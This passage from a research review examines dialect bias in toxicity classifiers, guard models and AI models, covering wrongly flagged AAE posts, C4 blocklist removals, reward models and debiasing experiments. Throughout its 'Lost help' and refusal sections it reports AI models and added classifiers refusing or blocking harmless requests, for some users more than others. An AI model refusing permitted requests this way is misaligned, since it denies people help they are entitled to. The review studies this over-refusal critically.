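| AAE, no stated identity | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 0.8% |

This is clear evidence of unequal treatment by Gemma, because changing "White" to "Black" raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points when the sentences to complete were the same. An assistant that stores a user's race in its memory might treat that user differently in later conversations, though the study did not test this.

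In Haq and Saldías's study, only Singlish reduced refusals compared with the plain standard English instruction. The refusal rate for AAE was slightly higher, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Haq and Saldías argue that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that reduces refusals to near zero, but that describes the comparison with instructions that state an identity.

Haq and Saldías counted any failure to complete the sentence as a refusal, and 97.8% of these failures were requests for clarification, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than safety refusals. Gemma explicitly declined only 38 times in more than 13,000 responses, including 15 times when the user said he was white and 7 times when he said he was Black. A user who has to explain himself again still gets worse service, but the study provides little evidence about whether Gemma treats Black users' requests as dangerous.

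The test of dialect was also narrow. The researchers drafted the AAE and Singlish instructions with help from language models and checked them against linguistic guides, but not with native speakers. Each dialect appeared in only one instruction, and the sentence to complete was always in standard English, so the results may not hold for someone who writes a whole conversation in AAE.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found only a small difference in refusal rates. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of AAE prompts and 39% of standard English ones, while GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 refused almost no prompts in either dialect. Llama's refusals usually cited concerns about profiling or judging a person, so the task seems to have mattered more than the dialect.

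The two kinds of system plausibly differ because developers train them for different tasks. A toxicity classifier learns to score offensiveness, which its training data may link with AAE vocabulary. An assistant learns to refuse requests for harmful help, and asking for a one-sentence answer is harmless in any dialect. The AAE instruction also contained no swear words or reclaimed slurs, which account for much of the flagging of real AAE tweets.

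An assistant's model can still be biased against AAE when it is used as a classifier, and nearly all the models in Törnberg's tests had this bias. The same model could therefore help someone write a post in AAE and then flag that post if a platform used the model to moderate posts.

Fewer flags can also mean that a system is less able to interpret a community's language. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety software, tested a small version of Qwen3Guard on posts in eleven languages. It wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless posts in Hindi written in Latin letters, compared with 40% to 50% in the other ten languages. But it missed 72% of the Hindi posts that expressed hate without slurs or insults, compared with 15% of the English ones. A version with more than ten times as many parameters missed 77% of these Hindi posts, even though it missed fewer such posts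 than the small version in nine of the other ten languages.

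## What wrong flags cost the people affected

Error rates measure how often a classifier is wrong, but not how much its mistakes hurt people. When a platform deletes a harmless joke, the writer loses a post and perhaps an account. When a developer filters the joke out of training data, the writer may never find out, but later models learn from less text in the writer's dialect. An assistant may also refuse to help a user write the joke.

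Researchers who want to trace any of these losses to a wrong flag have to show that the content was harmless, that an automated system flagged it, and that the loss followed. Most of the evidence shows only one or two of these things.

### Lost speech

For their 2021 paper *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 Americans whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. 29% had lost content and 12% had lost an account. The researchers deliberately recruited many transgender people, members of racial minorities and conservatives, so the comparisons between groups are more useful than these totals, which do not describe Americans in general.

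| Groups compared | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender / cisgender | 46% / 26% | 19% / 10% |
| Conservative / moderate | 34% / 25% | 21% / 10% |
| Black / white | no significant difference | 16% / 10% |

The gaps remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics. But they did not ask about removals that people accepted, so a group whose members object more readily would appear to have more removals.

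In a second survey, 207 people from the three groups described the posts that sites had removed. Conservatives more often described posts that broke the rules, including misinformation (20%) and nudity or other adult content that the site banned (14%). Among trans participants, 21% had posts removed as adult content even though the posts followed the site's rules. These included information about surgery and, in one case, videos of the user's cats. Trans participants were also more likely to have

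criticism of men, white people or other dominant groups removed (15%), and Black participants were more likely to have posts about racism or racial justice removed (11%). Haimson and colleagues conclude that removals of conservatives' posts tended to be correct, while removals of trans and Black participants' posts tended to be mistakes or to fall into gray areas of the rules.

The researchers never saw the posts, so they had to compare people's descriptions with the sites' rules. They disclose that all of them are politically liberal and none is Black. Researchers with other politics might have sorted the borderline cases differently.

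The survey's results also include no category for memes or dialect, and only three of the 207 participants described losing a post over a slur they had used about themselves. It is unclear how many removals were automatic. Participants attributed 68% of content removals to the platform, which could mean software or an employee, and 23% to another user acting as a moderator.

Some participants described how a particular removal affected them. A trans man whose coming-out post disappeared within an hour took it as a reminder that "trans people don't get a place on social media". After Facebook removed a Black participant's post about racism, the participant wrote, "I found a safer platform." But Haimson and colleagues counted the kinds of posts people lost, not the effects, so the study does not show how many people left a platform or stopped writing about a subject.

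Exclusion and erasure online also affect the livelihoods of transgender and nonbinary users, according to *Study* (Hindi, 2024), a University of Michigan news article. The underlying research drew on public comments to the Oversight Board about two posts that Instagram had removed, which showed trans users without shirts. People who write to the Board probably have stronger grievances than most users, so their comments are better evidence that this harm occurs than of how common it is.

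Some losses begin with reports from other users rather than with a classifier. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites research on organized campaigns to report LGBTQ+ people and sex workers until a platform silences or bans them. Three participants in the second survey by Haimson and colleagues described such mass reporting.

Self-censorship is harder to measure because the posts people decide not to write leave no record. It can be visible in altered spelling, and *Data Caricatures* gives examples of web text in AAE whose writers had masked their swear words. But people also mask swear words to be polite, so the spelling alone does not show that they were worried about a filter.

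People in communities that lose harmless posts may not want less moderation. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), women, racial minorities and lesbian, gay and bisexual people were generally more likely than others to ask for the removal of the same comments. The estimated chance of asking was 39% for Asian participants, 35% for Black participants and 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual participants, the last only two points higher than for everyone else. These participants were judging other people's comments, and someone can want stricter enforcement against abuse while objecting to the loss of their own harmless posts. A platform that simply enforced its rules less would address the lost posts but not the abuse.

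### Lost representation

Suppose a woman writes a blog post about her brother's new job, mostly in AAE, and quotes a friend who greeted him with the n-word. In April 2019 a crawler copies the page into Common Crawl, from which developers built the C4 corpus. The post passes the first filters, which remove lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences, among other things. The blocklist then removes the whole post because of the greeting, since it drops every page that contains a listed word even once.

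According to Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the list began as a way to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. A wrong block there costs one suggestion. In C4 it costs a whole document, as the table shows. (Tokens are words and punctuation marks, and the AAE counts come from *Data Caricatures*.)

| Stage | Documents | Tokens | Documents classed as AAE |
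|---|---|---|---|
| English pages in the archive | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | no count |
| After the first filters | 395 million | 198 billion | 447,032 |
| After the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion | 280,604 |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues found that it removed 42% of the documents classed as AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

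These are removal rates, not error rates, because nobody checked how many of the AAE documents were harmless. Dodge and colleagues did examine the list's removals overall, sorting 100,000 removed documents into groups by vocabulary. Only 31% of the documents fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. They also read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Many of the removals in this sample were therefore mistakes, but most were of the kind the list's users intended.

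The dialect labels are a bigger problem. Dodge and colleagues and *Data Caricatures* both identified AAE with the 2016 dialect model, which was trained on tweets. For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of AAE checked web documents that the model had classed as AAE. They found recognizable features of the dialect in 45% of the documents the model rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. If such pages contain blocklisted words more often than ordinary AAE writing does, the 42% figure overstates how much AAE the blocklist removed.

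Even if the figure is right, the blocklist explains only part of the shortage. Documents classed as AAE made up 0.11% of the corpus before the blocklist was applied and 0.07% after. If the list had removed AAE at the same rate as everything else, the share would still have been only about 0.11%, or roughly one document in 900.

Other filters may account for some of the remaining shortage. C4 keeps only pages that software rates at least 99% likely to be English, and some language filters score AAE lower than mainstream English. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters and found that 13 scored AAE lower, though the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues shows that filters can differ a lot. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that common website blocklists wrongly include popular blogging platforms, which would exclude everyone who writes there.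 But *Data Caricatures* suggests that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because transcripts of everyday AAE conversation are rare online. AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the 12 public corpora it examined, except for an educational corpus where the share was even lower.

Restoring the missing pages might not teach models AAE accurately either. The native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those seemed machine-made, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in marketing. The native speakers also marked about a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 as reinforcing stereotypes, but their agreement on which ones was no better than chance.

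### From missing text to a worse model

Dodge and colleagues argue that models trained without text by and about minorities will handle such text poorly, but they did not train any models to test this. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) ran a related experiment, trying four ways to make the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, less toxic. The first trained the model further on harmless comments. Two others steered its choice of words, one with a toxicity classifier and one with a second language model. The last generated ten continuations and kept the one a classifier rated least toxic.

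To measure the side effects, they used perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Steering GPT-2 with a toxicity classifier multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Xu and colleagues also compared AAE tweets with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. Perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions before any detoxification, and almost 400 times as high when they steered GPT-2 strongly with the second language model.

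Crowd workers also compared the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. They rated the detoxified versions worse on AAE prompts than on white-aligned ones, especially at staying on topic, though some workers may have been unfamiliar with AAE.

The experiment shows that detoxification caused the loss, because the same model got worse after it. It is weaker evidence that wrong labels were responsible. Xu and colleagues blame toxicity datasets in which AAE and mentions of minorities are too often labeled toxic, but they did not repeat the experiment with better labels. The training data were online comments, and AAE tweets may have differed from those comments more than white-aligned tweets did. GPT-2 is also far older than today's assistants.

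Developers often train newer assistants with a reward model, which scores possible replies so that the assistant learns to produce high-scoring ones. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and again after rule-based software had rewritten the prompts and replies in AAE. On the AAE versions, all 17 models picked the better reply less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. All 17 also gave the AAE replies lower scores overall.

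However, the results were different for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs with the same meaning in both dialects, nine models scored the AAE version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher and two showed no clear difference. The reward models may therefore have penalized the software's awkward rewriting as much as AAE. AAE speakers who had earlier judged texts from part of the software rated the meaning as well preserved (4.7 out of 5) but the wording as only moderately natural (3.0). The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because most were tweets and none included a prompt.

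All the models also favored answering AAE prompts in mainstream English, but this may not hurt users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

Two examples from Mire and colleagues suggest how a dialect bias could affect refusals. For the question "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?", one reward model scored a supportive reply above a flat refusal when the replies were in mainstream English, but scored the refusal higher when they were in AAE. For a request for a partner's phone PIN, another model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored a reply revealing the PIN higher in AAE. Mire and colleagues did not train an assistant with any of these models, so the examples show what training might reward, not what replies AAE speakers received.

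### Lost help

Some developers publish how often their assistants refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives the rates for three Claude models that Anthropic released in 2025: 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's wrong refusals mainly concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

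Users can run into wrong blocks even when a model itself rarely refuses harmless requests, because separate classifiers can also block them. Anthropic describes the wrong-refusal rates of its 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "very low". For their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests that discussed sensitive topics", but Anthropic ran that test on Mythos 5.1, the version for approved organizations. The public version, Fable 5.1, is the same model with additional classifiers for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic expects its cybersecurity classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution", although fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

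Those blocks can be numerous. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The eliminated blocks were not necessarily all mistakes, since Anthropic may also have decided to allow some borderline requests. Fable 5.2, which replaced Fable 5.1 in November, still has what Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards".

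Breaking refusals down by subject helps a biologist judge how likely they are to be wrongly blocked, but it doesn't help a speaker of African American English (AAE). The system card for Fable 5.1 has sections on political bias, social bias in answering questions and election integrity, but none on dialect. OpenAI's cards can be less detailed than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called that model's card "stingy" by comparison.

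An assistant's low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate for one community, just as a platform's low overall rate of wrong flags can. Suppose 100 of 10,000 harmless test requests were in African American English (AAE), and an assistant refused 10 of those and 13 of the rest. Its overall refusal rate would be 0.23%, the same as Opus 4.5's, but its rate for AAE requests would be 10%.

There is little evidence that current assistants have a gap this large. In the tests of older models, writing in AAE barely changed refusal rates, although Gemma more often failed to complete a sentence when the user said he was Black. But refusal rates leave out some of the harm, because they don't count vague or watered-down answers. They also don't show how much the user needed the answer, or whether explaining the request would have been enough to get it.

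Some users change how they write before an assistant can refuse their request. Mire and colleagues cite studies in which AAE speakers switched to mainstream English to get better results from chatbots and speech recognition, and found the extra effort frustrating and alienating. Xu and colleagues had warned of this in 2021. These users were adapting to systems that handled AAE poorly, not to safety classifiers that wrongly flagged them. The habit also makes wrong refusals harder to detect, because if AAE speakers avoid the dialect when they use an assistant, its logs will contain few AAE requests, and a developer who checks them may find no problem.

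## Do better labels and training data fix the problem?

A developer who finds too many wrong flags can change the labels, the mix of training examples or the training method, and retrain the classifier. Earlier experiments suggest this can help. Labelers called fewer tweets offensive when Sap and colleagues told them about the dialect, and Dixon and colleagues reduced bias against identity terms by adding harmless examples. Bates and colleagues, however, got mixed results when they reorganized training memes by template. To test a change fully, researchers have to retrain the classifier, count the wrong flags in the affected group and check whether the classifier now misses more harmful content. They often leave out the last step.

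### Relabeling compared with automatic fixes

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares relabeling the data with methods that keep the original labels. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on about 86,000 tweets from the dataset by Founta and colleagues.

One method discourages the classifier from using dialect as a shortcut. A small helper model first learns to predict toxicity from only a tweet's estimated dialect. The main classifier then trains in combination with the helper, so it gains little by learning what dialect alone predicts. The researchers discard the helper after training.

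Other methods remove training examples so easy that they may be teaching a shortcut. AFLite trains many simple classifiers and discards the tweets that most of them get right. DataMaps tracks how confident a model is in each tweet's label during training and sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard. Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the tweets each time and also trained on a random third for comparison.

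For each classifier, the table shows the share of harmless tweets in African American English (AAE) that it flagged and its F1 score, which reflects both wrong flags and misses. The last column shows the share of Black authors' tweets flagged minus the share of white authors' tweets flagged, in a separate set of 12,000 tweets whose authors had reported their race.

| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | F1 | Gap between Black and white authors |
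|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 92.3 | 5.4 points |
| Trained against the dialect shortcut | 16.1% | 92.3 | 5.1 points |
| Random third | 16.7% | 92.2 | 5.0 points |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 91.9 | 4.3 points |
| DataMaps, ambiguous third | 16.0% | 92.5 | 5.4 points |
| DataMaps, hard third | 13.7% | 92.6 | 5.3 points |
| DataMaps, easy third | 19.5% | 91.9 | 7.8 points |
| Relabeled AAE tweets | 12.7% | 91.6 | 3.7 points |

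Training the classifier not to use dialect as a shortcut barely helped. Training only on the hard tweets did nearly as well as relabeling on the first measure and did not lower F1, but it left the gap between Black and white authors almost unchanged. Only relabeling clearly improved both measures, but the classifier still flagged one in eight harmless AAE tweets.

Training against swear words had a larger effect. It reduced wrong flags on harmless tweets with swear words from 65% to 44%, but it also lowered F1 on the whole test set from 92.3 to 85.6.

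The experiment included too few harmless examples to show much about reclaimed slurs. The test set had 553 tweets with slurs or outdated terms for minorities, but judging by the published error rates, crowd annotators had labeled only 14 of them harmless. The original classifier flagged 12 of those 14, and most of the other methods did about the same.

### How the relabeling worked

Zhou and colleagues relabeled the tweets automatically. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four examples of AAE sentences rewritten in white-aligned English and had it rewrite the AAE tweets in the training data. In one tweet, "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass" became "don't be mad if I forget about you". If a classifier classified the new version of a toxic-labeled tweet as harmless, the researchers changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

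The method assumes that a tweet and its rewritten version deserve the same label, which fails if the rewriting softens an insult. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the label changes and agreed with 84% of them on average. If that sample is typical, about 150 of the 954 new labels were wrong. GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE, and the classifiers that labeled the rewritten tweets were trained on the crowd's labels.

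Every change also relabeled an AAE tweet from toxic to harmless. Even 954 such changes picked at random would probably have made the classifier more lenient toward AAE. Zhou and colleagues did not run that comparison, so the evidence that the method picked the right tweets comes mainly from the check of 50.

It is also unclear how much more harm the relabeled classifier missed. F1 fell by 0.7 points, but the test set still had the old labels, so a classifier that correctly left a mislabeled tweet unflagged would have been marked wrong. The study does not report a separate miss rate for AAE. Zhou and colleagues warned against using synthetic labels in practice and recommended recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the data.

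### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Adversarial training tries to stop a classifier from using dialect at all. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, built a system with three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict toxicity, and an adversary uses the same numbers to guess whether the tweet is in AAE. After ordinary training, the researchers alternated between improving the adversary and adjusting the other two parts to minimize

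α × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50%)

When the adversary can guess the dialect no better than chance, the numbers no longer reveal it. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

They trained one system on each of the two main Twitter datasets. They tested each system on the AAE tweets that crowd workers had labeled harmless, and on 20,000 other AAE tweets they assumed were harmless. The table shows the share of these tweets that the systems wrongly flagged as offensive or abusive.

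| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta and colleagues | Same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta and colleagues | 20,000 other tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| 2017 dataset | Same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| 2017 dataset | 20,000 other tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method helped modestly on one dataset and failed on the other, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each. Xia and colleagues point out that the crowd had labeled 97% of the AAE test tweets in the 2017 dataset toxic. That left only 49 harmless ones, so the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. But the small sample cannot explain why the system also did no better on the 20,000 other tweets.

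A shortage of harmless AAE examples in the training data may be the better explanation. According to *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), 98% of the AAE tweets in the 2017 dataset are labeled toxic, compared with 84% in the other dataset. Hiding the dialect doesn't give a classifier more examples of harmless AAE to learn from.

It may also remove information that the classifier needs. A classifier that cannot distinguish dialects has to treat "his ass" the same way whether it is an AAE pronoun or a rude remark, so it will either flag the pronoun or miss some rude remarks.

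The experiment offers some evidence of this problem but does not prove it. The adversary's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 points, which left much of the dialect information in place. When training continued past that point, accuracy at detecting toxicity dropped sharply. The classifier may have needed dialect to interpret the tweets, or it may have been using dialect to predict the crowd's biased labels. In the second case, part of the drop would reflect less agreement with biased labels rather than worse detection of toxicity.

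The opposite approach teaches the classifier to recognize dialect. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) trained models to detect social bias, with identifying AAE as a side task. This narrowed some, but not all, of the performance gaps between AAE and other text.

### Changing the mix of examples

A classifier may also flag a dialect because its training data contained none of it. Kim and colleagues had found that the image-prompt filter NSFW-T flagged harmless AAE prompts twice as often as standard English ones. To test whether missing dialect data could be the cause, they retrained the same kind of model, keeping the amount of training data fixed and varying the split between standard English and the five other varieties.

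When the classifier was trained only on standard English, its false-positive rates for the other five varieties differed from its standard English rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. When it was trained on equal amounts of all six, the difference disappeared, and it caught just as many harmful prompts. Even 1% of dialect text in the training data, or about 40 prompts spread over five dialects, reduced the difference to about 0.1 points.

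When only 0.5% of the data was in dialect, the average difference was 5.2 points. The researchers then balanced each small batch of training examples, reusing scarce ones so that harmful and harmless prompts in each variety appeared equally often. This reduced the difference to 3.0 points. A more complex method that also gives extra weight to the worst-performing group did about as well (2.9 points). But results varied so much between training runs that even the gain from balancing is uncertain.

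The near-perfect scores are a reason for caution. The harmless prompts came from captions of everyday photos and the harmful ones from a safety benchmark, so the classifier may have learned to tell the two sources apart instead of recognizing harm. GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect versions for both training and testing. Training on forty real posts by AAE speakers would probably not have closed the gap on other real posts so easily.

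Adding harmless examples to the training data can greatly reduce wrong flags, as a newer guard model for Arabic shows. In *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026) trained JAIS, an Arabic language model, on prompts of which about 80% were unsafe. The model flagged 6,426 of the 7,809 test prompts, but only 3,851 were unsafe, so it wrongly flagged at least 2,575, or 65% of the harmless prompts. After the researchers added 7,607 harmless prompts to the training data, the model flagged 3,888 test prompts, and its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe prompts) rose from 0.624 to 0.984.

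They had also split the training labels by dialect, so the model learned separate categories for Modern Standard Arabic (the formal written variety) and for everything else. This raised macro-F1 only from 0.983 to 0.984. Dialect information apparently adds little to overall performance once the model has enough harmless examples.

### Training on matched pairs

Extra harmless examples may teach a model more if they closely resemble harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) took pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and added the harmless ones to an assistant's training data. On pairs left out of training, wrong refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, but the share of harmful requests the assistant failed to refuse rose from 8.1% to 12.3%.

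If harmless and harmful requests are equally common, the change is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a wrong refusal. If only 1% of requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be nearly 700 times as bad to outweigh the benefit. A miss could be that bad when someone asks for help with a biological weapon, but hardly when someone asks for a rude joke.

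The ratio of toxic to seemingly toxic examples in the training data also matters. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model to separate toxic prompts from prompts that only seem toxic. The model did best with two or three toxic prompts for each seemingly toxic one. With fewer, it did not learn to separate the two kinds, and with five, the toxic prompts dominated the training.

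Matched pairs can also contain the same message in two dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, a May 2026 study, paired AAE tweets with standard English versions written by people. It had Llama 3.1 8B rate each version from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness, then fine-tuned the model to give both versions the score it had originally given the standard English one.

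| | AAE tweets refused | Standard English tweets refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42% | 39% |
| After fine-tuning | 5.46% | 2.85% |

Refusals became much rarer in both dialects, and the gap between them shrank slightly, from 3 percentage points to 2.6. But the relative gap grew, with the model going from 1.08 to 1.9 times as likely to refuse an AAE tweet as a standard English one.

The model was mostly refusing to judge people, though, and that is arguably the right response to a request to rate a stranger's intelligence from one tweet. Every fine-tuning example had scores as its answer, so the model may simply have learned to give scores. Fine-tuning on standard English tweets alone might have reduced refusals just as much, but the researchers did not test this.

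When the model rated tweets one at a time, fine-tuning narrowed the gap between dialects for about half of the traits, including laziness and incoherence, but widened it for others, including aggression and rudeness. A platform that used such a model to detect rude posts might therefore treat AAE speakers worse after the fine-tuning.

### Training data from the affected communities

Developers can also collect data from the people a classifier serves badly. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *AFRIGUARD* for ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. They drew up ten categories of harm with advice from experts on AI governance in Africa, then had the language model Grok 3 write scenarios set in particular countries. Each scenario came with two safe and two unsafe prompts. One scenario is about fake charities for refugees in the Congolese city of Goma.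 A safe prompt for it is a question about how to register a charity, and an unsafe one is a request for a fraudulent fundraising email.

Three native speakers labeled each prompt as safe or unsafe. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and native speakers corrected them. The researchers then trained a guard model with 270 million parameters on this dataset and a larger synthetic one covering 40 countries. They report that it is competitive with models up to 30 times its size, such as the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma. A model this small needs much less computing power, which matters to organizations that have little of it.

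Azime and colleagues report the guard's performance as F1, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from fewer wrong flags. In the African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other existing guard models tended to flag harmless prompts. A new model could therefore beat Llama Guard on F1 by catching more harm, without flagging fewer harmless prompts.

The data also test local knowledge better than they test slang or in-group humor. Grok wrote the prompts in English, and a question about registering a charity is harmless however it is worded. On average, all three labelers agreed on 98.8% of the safe and unsafe labels, after the researchers asked teams with low agreement to check their work. Agreement that high suggests most of the prompts were clear-cut, unlike posts with reclaimed slurs.

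A little evidence suggests that training on community data helps with AAE. Dorn and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with Latimer, a language model fine-tuned on community-driven texts. Latimer had a slightly smaller gap in false positives for anger and disgust between AAE tweets and other tweets. But the task was detecting emotions, not harmful content, and the models may differ in more than their fine-tuning.

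### Whether the gains reach the affected groups

The guard model by Khairallah and Zubiaga classified 98% of prompts correctly overall and 93.6% of those in Moroccan Arabic, its worst dialect. Their published figures imply a much larger gap in wrong flags, from about 1% of harmless prompts in Modern Standard Arabic to 16% (20 of 123) in Moroccan Arabic. The harmless prompts they added were all in Modern Standard Arabic, and they do not report how adding them changed the results for each dialect.

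The choice of test set can hide such a gap. XSTest mainly tests alarming words in ordinary English, so a guard model could match the 4% false-positive rate that Islam and colleagues reported for LR-Guard on XSTest and still flag most reclaimed slurs.

Gaps between languages also persist in some recent models. Azime and colleagues had three of them judge other models' replies. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced, failed to give a judgment, or was blocked from giving one, for 12 of 350 safe English prompts (3.4%) and 40 of 370 safe African-language prompts (10.8%). Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had no such failures on 823 safe prompts in either condition, which shows that the gap was avoidable. Grading replies is an unusual task, so ordinary users may not have experienced the same gap.

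Error rates by group are not always enough to choose a remedy. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026), a study of language models as hate speech classifiers, found that a model called GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Of the 13 statements about Black people that it wrongly flagged, 8 contained reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When the researchers compared the same sentences with different groups named, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Training on more neutral sentences about Black people might correct a reaction to mentions of them, but it would probably leave most of GLM's errors in place.

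## Do definitions, speaker information and community judgement help?

A platform can change how it judges each post without training its classifier on reclaimed slurs. It can write its rules into a prompt, add information about the author, let a community choose whose judgments count, or send doubtful posts to a human reviewer.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

A traditional classifier learns a platform's rules from labeled examples, so new rules usually require new labels and retraining. A language model can instead read the rules along with each post. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models built for this. The operator puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the post in the user message. The model reasons through the policy and returns a verdict in the requested format.

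OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and a few short borderline examples. A policy on slurs could define reclamation and contrast the greeting in the group chat, which is allowed, with the same word aimed at a stranger. The guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens, or about a page, because a longer policy may confuse the model. Platforms' policies are much longer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,014 words for Bluesky and 26,298 for Meta.

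Running such a model takes more time and computing power than a traditional classifier, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content to send to the larger model. The larger model can clear a greeting that a small classifier flagged, but it never receives abuse that the small classifiers missed. *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard model that also takes its policies at run time, can save time by writing out its reasoning only for the policies it predicts will be hard to apply.

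OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better at its own task. On OpenAI's internal test with several policies, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes the models as text-only, so they cannot judge images such as the sad frog.

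### A test on Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues gave newer models Bluesky's policy and tested them on 4,000 real posts, many with images. Two of the researchers labeled each post, and a third settled disagreements. A quarter of the posts were sampled at random from the site, and 2.7% of those were unsafe. Another quarter came from verified news outlets, universities, governments and similar organizations, and none of those posts were unsafe. The table shows results for models that received the full policy, except where noted.

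| System | Random posts: flags that were correct | Random posts: unsafe ones caught | Organizations' safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0% |
| Llama 4 | 30% | 83% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, its own policy | 9% | 42% | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 16% | 50% | 4.5% |
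| Shieldstral | 7% | 96% | 7.3% |

Written rules helped. When the models received only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's labels, they flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number they flagged. With Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4 flagged fewer safe posts and caught more unsafe ones. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the researchers had labeled the posts by Bluesky's rules. Llama Guard 4 still did worse than Llama 4, the general model it comes from. Shieldstral, a safety model trained to accept different policies, flagged a third of the random posts.

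Almost half of even the best model's flags were wrong. The figures imply that Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged only 1% to 2% of the harmless random posts, but those posts outnumbered unsafe ones by about 36 to 1.

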